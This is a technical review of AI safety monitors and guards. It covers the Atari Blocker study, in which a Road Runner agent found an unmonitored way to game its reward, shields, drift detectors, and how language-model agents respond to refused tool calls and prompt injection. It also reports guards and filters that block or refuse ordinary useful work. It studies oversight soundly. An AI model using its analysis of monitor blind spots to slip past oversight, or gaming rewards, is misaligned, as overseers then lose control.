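Retraining can repeat the problem, because each version of the monitor shapes the data for the next. Performative prediction is the study of predictions that change the data used to judge them. A monitor is stable if retraining on the data collected while it is active produces the same monitor, but a stable monitor can still be wrong. For example, a monitor that blocks all deliveries at night will never collect evidence that some of them are safe.

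A simple first step is to record the actions an agent proposes as well as their outcomes. In tests described in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026), the language model Llama 3.1 attempted a violation in 82% of cases under one type of pressure, but external controls stopped half of these attempts. A developer who looked only at the 41% of cases in which a violation took effect would underestimate how often the agent attempted one.

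### Human overseers in three Atari games

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) trained a monitor to imitate a human overseer. For about four hours, one of the researchers watched a new reinforcement learning agent play a slowed-down video game and replaced any catastrophic action with a safe one. The agent received a penalty each time. The system stored each state, the proposed action and whether the overseer blocked it.

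The researchers then trained an image classifier, the Blocker, to predict the overseer's decisions. They set its threshold to miss as few catastrophes as possible, even if that meant some unnecessary blocks. The Blocker replaced the human for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training. Without any overseer, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Result with the Blocker |
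|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | Shooting the agent's own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | Dying on the first level | Deaths per frame fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 |

In all three games, an overseer could prevent the catastrophe just before it happened, so blocking didn't require planning far ahead. The Pong Blocker also worked perfectly with other agents, including one that had previously been rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

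In Road Runner, an agent can score more by dying at the right moment, because it then repeats part of the easy first level. An early version of the Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, and deaths were rare at first. After 16 million frames, the agent found another way. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for its pursuer, the Coyote, to kill it. The Blocker did not classify this unusual position as dangerous, and the death rate rose almost to the level of an agent with no overseer.

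After the researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the 20,000 training frames and retrained the Blocker, the average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. At least some of the errors had therefore been in the training data from the start, but they did little damage until the agent's behaviour changed.

The same failure can happen whenever an agent keeps learning under a fixed, imperfect monitor. Suppose 100 harmful actions would each earn extra reward if carried out, and the monitor recognises and blocks 99 of them. If the agent tries all 100 equally often, the monitor catches 99% of its attempts. Only the action the monitor misses earns the extra reward, so training makes that action more common. If the agent eventually attempts no other harmful action, the monitor catches 0% of its harmful attempts, even though it still recognises the same 99 actions.

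Saunders and colleagues suggest that people return to label more data as the agent's behaviour changes. They estimate the human time needed as

time per label × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, collecting 120 examples of attempted catastrophes took about 4.4 hours, at 0.8 seconds per observation and one catastrophe every 166 observations. Once the agent had learned to avoid most catastrophes, it attempted only about one every 100,000 observations, and collecting 120 examples would take about 110 days. Penalising the agent for overridden actions can therefore make later training data for the monitor much slower to collect, because the agent proposes fewer of the actions the monitor needs to recognise.

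The Blocker still had to stay on, since the Pong agent attempted about one catastrophe per 100 games while it kept learning, apparently because it sometimes forgot what it had learned.

### Labelling blocked actions

People can judge a proposed action without seeing its outcome, as Saunders and colleagues' overseers did. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan built much of their benchmark this way. They interrupted desktop agents partway through tasks and had a second model propose 217 new actions, 105 of them meant to be unsafe. Annotators labelled each action using only the information a monitor would have. They judged 17 of those 105 actions harmless but irrelevant, and 19 of the other 112 unsafe.

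Imperfect labels can still help. In the 1,000-action example, suppose a reviewer labels the 100 blocked actions and is wrong 10% of the time. The reviewer marks 36 of the 40 harmful actions and 6 of the 60 safe ones as harmful. The 100 reviews therefore reduce the number of wrong harm labels from 60 to six.

The labels are still predictions, and reviewers may miss the same problems as the monitor. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) treats doctors' judgments about unobserved recoveries as useful but imperfect, and evaluates them separately from known outcomes. To improve the monitor's accuracy after overrides, the developer also has to include labeled proposals that the agent made after overrides, because labels from ordinary runs don't cover those states.

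If a developer randomly assigns runs to overseers who differ in strictness, the lenient ones will allow some actions that the strict ones would block, and the developer can observe what happens. But the outcomes of actions that every overseer blocks remain unobserved. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) examines the opportunities and risks of training on cases where experts agree.

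### Simulating blocked actions or allowing a few

Researchers can use a simulator to test what would have happened without an override. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues saved the full state of the robot and its policy every 8 or 10 steps, then restarted from the same saved state with different interventions. They ran 128,340 continuations from 1,562 original runs, or about 82 per run.

Their results show that the value of an intervention depends on what the robot does instead. In one setting, 66 runs failed. In 14 of them, there was a saved point from which the policy had an estimated chance of success of at least 50% if it carried on. That number rose to 33 if the robot first released any object it was holding and moved its arm back. With a policy that the researchers had deliberately weakened, the same manoeuvre reduced the number from 51 to 41 of 87 failed runs. An override can therefore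 be labelled "correct" or "mistaken" only for a particular substitute action.

Restarting from a saved state worked exactly in a test of 3,000 replays. Even so, some restarts reproduced the simulated sensor noise incorrectly, and the researchers had to rerun them. Real robots also involve contact forces, delays and damage that a simulator may get wrong.

*AgentGuard* (2026) compares coding-agent runs with and without a guard. Reviewers found that the guard prevented abnormal behaviour in 129 cases and introduced it in seven.

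Without a good simulator, a developer can let a random sample of blocked actions go ahead. If the monitor in the example allows 10 of its 100 blocked actions, about four will be harmful and six safe. Because the sample is random, the developer can multiply these counts by ten to estimate that 40 of the blocked actions are harmful and 60 are safe. The estimate of each number has a standard deviation of about 15, and getting it means allowing about four harmful actions. That may be acceptable if the harm is a scratched box or the loss of a file that has a backup. If the developer allows only actions with reversible effects, the sample provides no direct evidence about the others.

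### Updating a shield from new data

Some shields learn during use. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022) describes the simplest kind, which stores every catastrophic action with the state in which it happened and never allows that combination again. Several agents can share the list, so each mistake needs to happen only once among them. But the shield can't prevent the first occurrence, and the list doesn't cover similar states. A neural network could generalise to similar states, but it could also block safe actions or allow a known mistake again.

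The system also has to identify which action caused the accident, and that action may have made the accident unavoidable many steps before it happened. Shperberg and colleagues assume that the agent receives this information.

Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, estimate risks instead. Their shield is given the states that can follow each action but has to learn the probabilities, so it estimates each action's risk as a range that narrows with more data. If the range is 10% to 30% and the limit is 20%, a cautious shield uses the upper figure and blocks the action, while an optimistic one uses the lower figure and allows it.

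When the cautious shield blocks an action because its risk is uncertain, it also prevents the agent from collecting data that could reduce the uncertainty. Brorholt and colleagues therefore have the agent take a random action on 5% of training steps, including actions the shield would block. They don't exclude actions that could cause irreversible harm, so the method suits settings where some accidents in training are acceptable.

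In most of the five simulated environments, the adaptive shield led to about as many training violations as a shield that knew the true probabilities. But the cautious shield wasn't always safer than the optimistic one. In an aircraft task, the agent found an imperfect route early and collected a lot of data there. The cautious shield had less data about better routes, so it rated them as riskier and kept the agent on the first one.

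Updating the shield more often could also make the agent less safe. In a task where the agent had to get past a predator, the final policy was unsafe in 9.7% of runs when the shield was updated every 250 training runs, but in 3.7% when it was updated every 1,500. Early updates use little data, and each change to the shield also changes the environment the policy has to learn. In another task, frequent updates made the agent safer but left it with almost no reward.

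### Wider margins when the monitor is uncertain

A monitor can also demand a larger safety margin when its predictions are unreliable. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* uses conformal prediction, which sets the margin from past prediction errors. With t past errors and an allowed failure rate δ, the basic method sorts the errors from smallest to largest and uses the one at position

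⌈(t + 1)(1 − δ)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 errors and δ = 5%, the margin is the 95th smallest error. The next error will be within this margin at least 95% of the time, provided it comes from the same mix of situations as the earlier ones.

This guarantee is an average over all steps, so it can hold even if the margin fails after overrides. If 2% of steps follow an override, the margin could be too small on every one of them and still be large enough on 95% of all steps. An adaptive version changes the margin as new errors arrive, but a short run after an override may provide too few errors for it to adjust. A developer could calculate a separate margin for these steps, given enough data.

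Seo and colleagues train several models to predict each action's outcome and measure how much the predictions disagree. If disagreement passes a threshold, their filter treats the predicted situation as a failure and steers away from it, which can make overrides lead back to familiar states. The threshold limits how often the filter rejects familiar situations by mistake, but it can't guarantee that the filter recognises unfamiliar ones, because the researchers have no unfamiliar examples to calibrate it with.

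Caution can also stop the agent from finishing its task. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) uses recorded steps with known safety labels to estimate how many safe actions a filter would refuse. In the one environment tested, two filters refused so many safe actions that the agent missed most of its goals. A third filter, which used a separate representation trained for safety, prevented most collisions with a block, and the agent reached as many goals as it did without a filter.

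### Detecting unfamiliar states

A separate detector can warn that the monitor may be unreliable in the current situation. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors on a simulated lunar lander with nine kinds of fault. In the fault most like an override, the lander's engine control got stuck, so the executed action often differed from the one the policy had chosen. The best detector had an AUROC of 0.919, which is the chance that it rated a step after the fault as more unusual than a normal one. Guessing would score 0.5. The best score was 0.636 for a fault that changed the lander's motion only when it used its main engine.

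A stuck control may be easier to detect than an override because it repeats one action regardless of the consequences, while a safety filter usually makes smaller, safer changes. The study also used only one policy and 20 runs per fault.

A developer can test over many runs whether the states after overrides differ from the monitor's training data. *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (Hindy, Luo and colleagues, 2024) trains a classifier to tell old samples from new ones. If nothing has changed, the classifier can do no better than chance. A running score starts at 1, rises by 46% after each correct guess and falls by 46% after each wrong one. Thirteen correct guesses in a row are enough to bring it past 100. If there is no real shift, the chance that the score ever reaches 100 is at most 1%.

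In simulations of an aircraft taxiing by camera, this test detected added image noise after an average of 15 samples and a new airport after 22, compared with 38 and 63 for an earlier method. The test wasn't designed for overrides, but a developer could apply it to the states that follow them. A monitor can still be accurate in a state it has never seen, so an alarm would be a reason to label some of those states and check the monitor's accuracy on them.

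Saunders and colleagues propose using such detectors to decide when a human overseer needs to watch. The overseer could rest while the agent stays in familiar parts of a game and return as the agent approaches a new room. To prevent every catastrophe, the detector would have to catch every new danger, a much higher standard than the lunar lander detectors reached.

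## What do language-model agents do after an action is blocked?

A language-model agent acts through tool calls, which are structured requests such as a database lookup or a file edit. A guard is an automatic overseer that checks each call before it runs. When the guard refuses a call, the files and accounts stay as they were, whereas a safety filter that overrides a robot arm leaves the arm somewhere its policy didn't send it. The refusal changes only the record of the task so far, but the model chooses its next action based on that record.

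### What a refusal adds to the state

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, define the state at turn t as the whole interaction up to that point:

sₜ = (x, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁)

Here x is the task, each a is an action, and each o is the environment's reply. If a guard refuses action aₜ, the next state is

sₜ₊₁ = (sₜ, aₜ, refusal)

After a guard blocks a call, the model's input ends with the call that never ran and a message refusing it. Demonstrations recorded without a guard contain no such histories, so a model trained only on them would first see a refusal in deployment. Refusals can be fairly common there. In tests reported in *LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), a guard that gave no reasons blocked 983 of 12,273 calls, or 8%. The study didn't measure how many refusals the models had seen in training, but general-purpose models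 have probably seen at least some similar messages, such as permission errors.

A refusal can also leave the environment in an unusual state without changing it. Suppose a coding agent renames a function in one file, and the guard then refuses its edit to a second file that uses the old name. The program no longer runs. Normally it would have been broken for only one step, but now the agent has to continue from that state.

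### Stalling

In *MENTOR*, Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) tested agents on workflows with written manuals, such as company rules for booking travel. The most common failure they saw with existing guards was stalling, where the agent repeats a blocked call or tries other blocked calls until it runs out of steps.

In one run, Gemma 4, a small open model, had to book a flight using details from an earlier reservation. The guard, a language model called DynaGuard, required the agent to get the user's confirmation first. The rule it cited covers only actions that update the booking database, but DynaGuard applied it to searches too. It blocked 50 calls in a row while the agent cycled through the same three lookups, and the run ended with nothing booked.

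This resembles chattering, except that a chattering drone returns to nearly the same state each time, while a language-model agent's state always changes because every refusal lengthens its history. The agent could respond differently to the tenth refusal than to the first, so whether it stalls depends on how the model has learned to respond to such histories. DynaGuard, however, received only the calls that had run, so its input barely changed from one block to the next and it kept giving the same explanation.

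Agents also get stuck in loops even when no guard blocks their actions. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, used a language model to classify the failures of an unguarded 32-billion-parameter software agent. Of the failed runs in which the agent never submitted a fix, 58% ended in a loop. A guard therefore does not cause all the repeated calls that occur under it, and a developer needs unguarded runs for comparison.

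### Explaining the refusal

Sankar and colleagues tested whether telling an agent why its action was blocked helps it recover. They used five open Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, and 278 simulated customer-service tasks in retail, air travel and telecoms. Each model attempted every task once without a guard, once with a guard that returned only a notice that the call had not run, and once with a guard that also named the broken rule and gave a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm an exchange. An agent recovered if it met the missing requirement and then carried out the blocked action.

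| | No guard | Refusal only | Refusal with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Blocked calls | n/a | 983 | 719 |
| Different actions refused | n/a | 620 | 526 |
| Recoveries | n/a | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |
| Refusals followed by the same call, refused again | n/a | 30% | 22% |

The rise in recoveries is statistically significant (p = 0.02), but the two-point gain in completed tasks is not (p = 0.13). Recoveries can't account for most of that gain. Two points is about 28 of the 1,390 runs in each condition, while the number of completed runs that included a recovery rose by only ten, from 25 to 35. The rest could be chance, or explanations may help in other ways, such as by reducing wasted calls.

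Agents completed significantly fewer tasks with a guard without explanations than with no guard (p = 0.007). When explanations were added, the remaining loss of 1.8 points was not significant (p = 0.21).

An agent often shouldn't try to get a refused action approved, so the 9.1% recovery rate may understate how well agents responded to refusals. In 344 of the 1,613 refusals across both guarded conditions, the right response was to make no call, because the action was already done or the rules prohibited it. In another 534, the agent needed a different tool, mostly because it had tried to operate the customer's own phone. An agent that responded correctly in these cases would not count as having recovered.

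The average also hides large differences between models:

| Model size (parameters) | Recoveries, refusal only | Recoveries, with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 5 of 307 | 5 of 276 |
| 2 billion | 8 of 141 | 13 of 104 |
| 4 billion | 9 of 56 | 12 of 42 |
| 9 billion | 9 of 57 | 8 of 46 |
| 27 billion | 3 of 59 | 10 of 58 |

The smallest model accounts for about half of the refused actions and almost never recovered. Without it, the recovery rates are 9% and 17%. The largest model recovered more often with explanations but completed fewer tasks, 71.2% compared with 75.9%. This drop is probably due to chance. The model completed 43 tasks only in the condition without explanations, and in 35 of these, it had no calls refused in the other condition and so received no explanations.

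Explaining why an action was blocked may not be enough to steer an agent to a safe solution. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan tested a desktop agent on 45 tasks that had added hazards but could still be completed safely. Without a guard, the agent completed 28 tasks safely and 17 unsafely. With their best guard, which explained its refusals, unsafe completions fell to 15, but safe completions stayed at 28.

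### Suggesting an allowed action

MENTOR, the guard that Anand and colleagues developed, gives the agent alternatives to the blocked action. Before deployment, language models translate the manual into formal rules about the order of calls and their arguments. The system uses the ordering rules to build a graph of the situations that can arise in a task. For each situation, it marks the calls that would leave the agent unable to comply with the manual and the calls that would bring the task closer to completion.

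When MENTOR blocks a call, it quotes the broken rule and suggests a specific call that the rules allow. If the agent tries to book a train before checking the distance, MENTOR suggests the distance check with the right cities filled in. If the agent requests business class on a short flight without a valid reason, MENTOR suggests the same booking in economy. In one such business-class task, another guard, AgentSpec, blocked the request in 13 of 20 runs without offering an alternative, and five runs ended with no flight booked. MENTOR also stops the agent from ending the task while a required step is missing, until a call limit is reached.

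The next table gives the share of tasks that two commercial models completed correctly in all five of five attempts:

| Task set | GPT-5.4 mini, no guard | GPT-5.4 mini, MENTOR | Haiku 4.5, no guard | Haiku 4.5, MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 62% | 77% | 64% | 72% |
| Sneaky Sasquatch | 49% | 63% | 58% | 72% |
| Retail | 21% | 40% | 23% | 26% |
| Airline | 34% | 61% | 55% | 64% |

Each figure has a standard error of 5 to 8 percentage points, so some of the smaller gains could be due to chance. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the suggestions from the effect of the blocks.

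The comparison with AgentSpec comes closer to isolating the effect of guidance, because Anand and colleagues wrote AgentSpec's rules with the same translation procedure they used for MENTOR. On the operations tasks, Gemma 4 scored 51% without a guard, 62% with AgentSpec and 72% with MENTOR. The ten-point difference between the guards is a rough estimate of what guidance adds, because they also interpret tool outputs differently and each score has a standard error of 7 points. With DynaGuard, Gemma 4 scored 28%, well below its score without a guard.

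Some small models couldn't make good use of written suggestions, so for open models MENTOR can act while the model is still writing the call. It gives zero probability to words that lead only to forbidden calls and raises the probability of words that lead to useful ones. This raised the scores of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 from roughly 5–20% to 30–60%. It also keeps many refusals out of the history, because the agent never finishes writing the forbidden call. The agent then has less to recover from, as with a shield that removes unsafe actions in advance.

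LeanGuard can search for a small change that would make a refused call acceptable. After the experiment, Sankar and colleagues ran this search on 252 refusals caused by a wrong argument, and it found an allowed version for 88 of them, typically in 2 milliseconds. Most of these corrections sent a refund to the original payment method. The agents never received them, so their effect on task success is unknown. In 22 of the 88 cases, the agent later made the same correction by itself, and it completed the task in 16 of them. Agents completed the task in 7 of the other 66 cases. But agents able to find the correction may also have been better at the rest of the task.

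A guard that suggests actions partly controls how the agent does the task, so its mistakes matter more. If a translated rule is wrong, the agent may follow a bad suggestion rather than just lose a good option. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that their translation procedure doesn't guarantee correct rules.

### Asking for a revised plan

A guard can also describe the problem and leave the agent to find an alternative. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRIAD, a system for legitimate tasks that contain a planted instruction (prompt injection). Before each action, a guard model outputs "proceed", "refuse" or "update". After "update", the agent receives written feedback and proposes a new plan, which the guard also checks. The agent gets at most three revisions per step.

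Sun and colleagues tested four agents, based on Qwen3-32B, Kimi 2.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, with instructions planted in either the user's request or a tool's output. The table gives averages over all of these tests:

| Guard | Original task completed | Attacker's goal achieved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | 74.4% |
| TRIAD with an untrained guard model | 26.4% | 5.5% |
| TRIAD with the trained guard model | 68.6% | 10.4% |

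The second and third rows use the same procedure and the same underlying model. Before training, the guard tended to refuse the whole task, which stopped attacks but also the user's work. After training, it asked for a revision more often. This more than doubled task completion, although somewhat more attacks succeeded.

Long exchanges between guard and agent were rare. Of 1,885 requests for a revision, 93.4% ended in "proceed" or "refuse" after one more round, and only 2.5% used up all the attempts.

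Unlike most guards, TRIAD keeps the rejected plan and the feedback in a temporary context and adds only the action that finally runs to the lasting record. Later steps therefore start from a history without refusals, which should look more like the model's training data. But the agent also has no record of the rejected plan and could propose it again. Sun and colleagues didn't test this choice separately.

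### Training on the agent's own mistakes

A developer has to train the model on histories that contain refusals to make them familiar. The closest published methods train software agents on histories that contain the agent's own mistakes.

Lauffer and colleagues first measured how far models trained to copy an expert model diverge from it. They ran the models and the expert on ten bug-fixing problems and converted each history into a list of numbers that represents its content. The distance between the models' histories and the expert's dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30, and then kept growing.

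In on-policy expert correction, the agent starts a run, and an expert model takes over at a random turn within the first 30 and finishes it. The expert isn't told that another model took the earlier steps. The developers keep only runs whose final code passes the tests and train the agent only on the expert's steps. The agent's own steps remain in the history as context, so it learns what to do after its mistakes without learning to make them.

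The main experiment used a Qwen2.5-Coder model with 32 billion parameters, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the expert. The test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems:

| Further training data | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 complete expert runs | 36.0% |
| 961 corrections and 961 complete expert runs | 39.0% |
| 961 corrections and 2,000 complete expert runs | 40.0% |

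The agent solved 20 more problems when the researchers replaced a third of the expert runs with corrections, keeping the amount of data about the same. They had to avoid training on the agent's own steps, which lowered the score from 40.0% to 31.8%. They also had to remove runs in which the agent had taken the same action three times in a row or read files 20 times in a row. Keeping those runs lowered the score to 36.4%, even though they were under 4% of the data and had all ended in success.

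Refused calls would probably need the same treatment. Training on a run in which an agent repeats a blocked call five times and then succeeds could teach the model to stall. The developer could leave refused calls in the history but exclude them from the actions the model learns to copy, and discard runs with many identical refusals in a row.

Li and colleagues trained software agents with the variant of DAgger in which the expert also acts on a random, shrinking share of turns. They call the agent the student and the expert the teacher. The students were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was a Qwen3 coding model with 30 billion. They trained on 2,338 software problems and took their test on 466 of the SWE-bench Verified problems:

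| Training method | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Copying complete teacher runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger, turn by turn | 27.3% | 29.8% |

In on-policy distillation, the student acts at every turn and the teacher scores each word the student writes. Early in training, the student often goes off track, so much of the teacher's scoring is spent on runs that are already failing. DAgger solved about 18 more problems than this method with each student. On a separate set of 100 problems, however, it solved only one more with the smaller student and three more with the larger.

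Both studies cover only the agents' own errors, and neither includes a guard that refuses calls. Li and colleagues' turn-by-turn method is closer to training with overrides, because the student often has to continue after the teacher acts, whereas in an on-policy expert correction the student never acts again once the expert takes over. A developer could extend either method by switching on the guard during data collection and having the expert choose the next action after each refusal. The expert would need to follow the guard's rules, or the agent would learn to follow one refused call with another.

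### Training for the rules of the runtime

Another approach is to teach the model the rules so that it proposes fewer forbidden calls. A language-model agent works inside a harness, the software that runs its tool calls, enforces permissions and decides when the task may end. In *Harness Policy Distillation*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) train a model for one harness.

One training method replays recorded reference runs through the harness and adds a short control document before each of the model's turns. For example, if the agent must look up an item before giving its final answer, the document states that the answer is blocked until the lookup is done, and then that it is allowed. The model trains on three tasks: choosing the next action from the ordinary history, choosing it from the history and the document together, and writing the document from the history alone. At deployment,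 the model receives only the history.

Zhu and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on 583 tool-use tasks in a harness called Pi:

| Training method | Tasks completed | Compliance with the harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1% | 19.9% |
| Copying reference actions | 2.1% | 55.9% |
| On-policy distillation | 15.6% | 66.2% |
| Harness policy distillation | 23.0% | 49.2% |

The new method completed the most tasks, but two other methods followed the rules more often. The model that copied reference actions followed the rules fairly often yet completed almost no tasks, so compliance by itself is a poor measure of usefulness.

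The training histories follow the reference runs, so this method mainly teaches the model which actions the harness accepts and gives it little practice in continuing after the harness refuses one. If the method works well, refusals become rarer in use, and the few that remain are less familiar to the model.

### How far the results apply to stronger models

The detailed measurements of recovery come from small open models, and the recovery rates probably don't apply to the strongest current models. In LeanGuard, the model with 27 billion parameters had 59 actions refused without explanation, compared with 307 for the smallest model. Both studies of expert corrections also began with agents that solved less than a third of the software problems, so those agents had much more room to improve than a leading model does.

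Feedback still seems to help larger models, but by varying amounts. When tool outputs contained planted instructions, TRIAD raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's task completion from 36.4% to 81.3%, but GPT-5.1's only from 70.4% to 72.8%. GPT-5.1 had resisted most of these attacks without help, so TRIAD had less to correct.

Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Guardian Agent Bench*, tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Pro, with guards that blocked faulty tool calls and returned corrections, such as the name of a missing parameter. The guards turned 19.9% of failures into successes, with a false positive rate of 0.5%. All six models did 2.8 to 7.7 points better with the guards than with safety instructions in the prompt. Most of the researchers work for Vectara, whose agent platform was part of the benchmark. The guards dealt mainly with mistakes in using tools, which may be easier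 to correct than forbidden actions.

Newer models have replaced all of these, and a stronger model may stall less often. But no agent can complete a task if the guard wrongly blocks every useful call, as DynaGuard did. The best response may then be to stop and report the problem, but a benchmark that counts only completed tasks would score that as a failure.

Expert corrections are harder to apply to the strongest models, because both studies relied on a more capable model as the teacher. Lauffer and colleagues suggest using human experts, or giving the teacher more computing time or hints. Harness policy distillation already does something similar by using the original model as the teacher and giving it the control document as extra information. A developer could therefore give a copy of a leading model the guard's rules and have it demonstrate what to do after a refusal.
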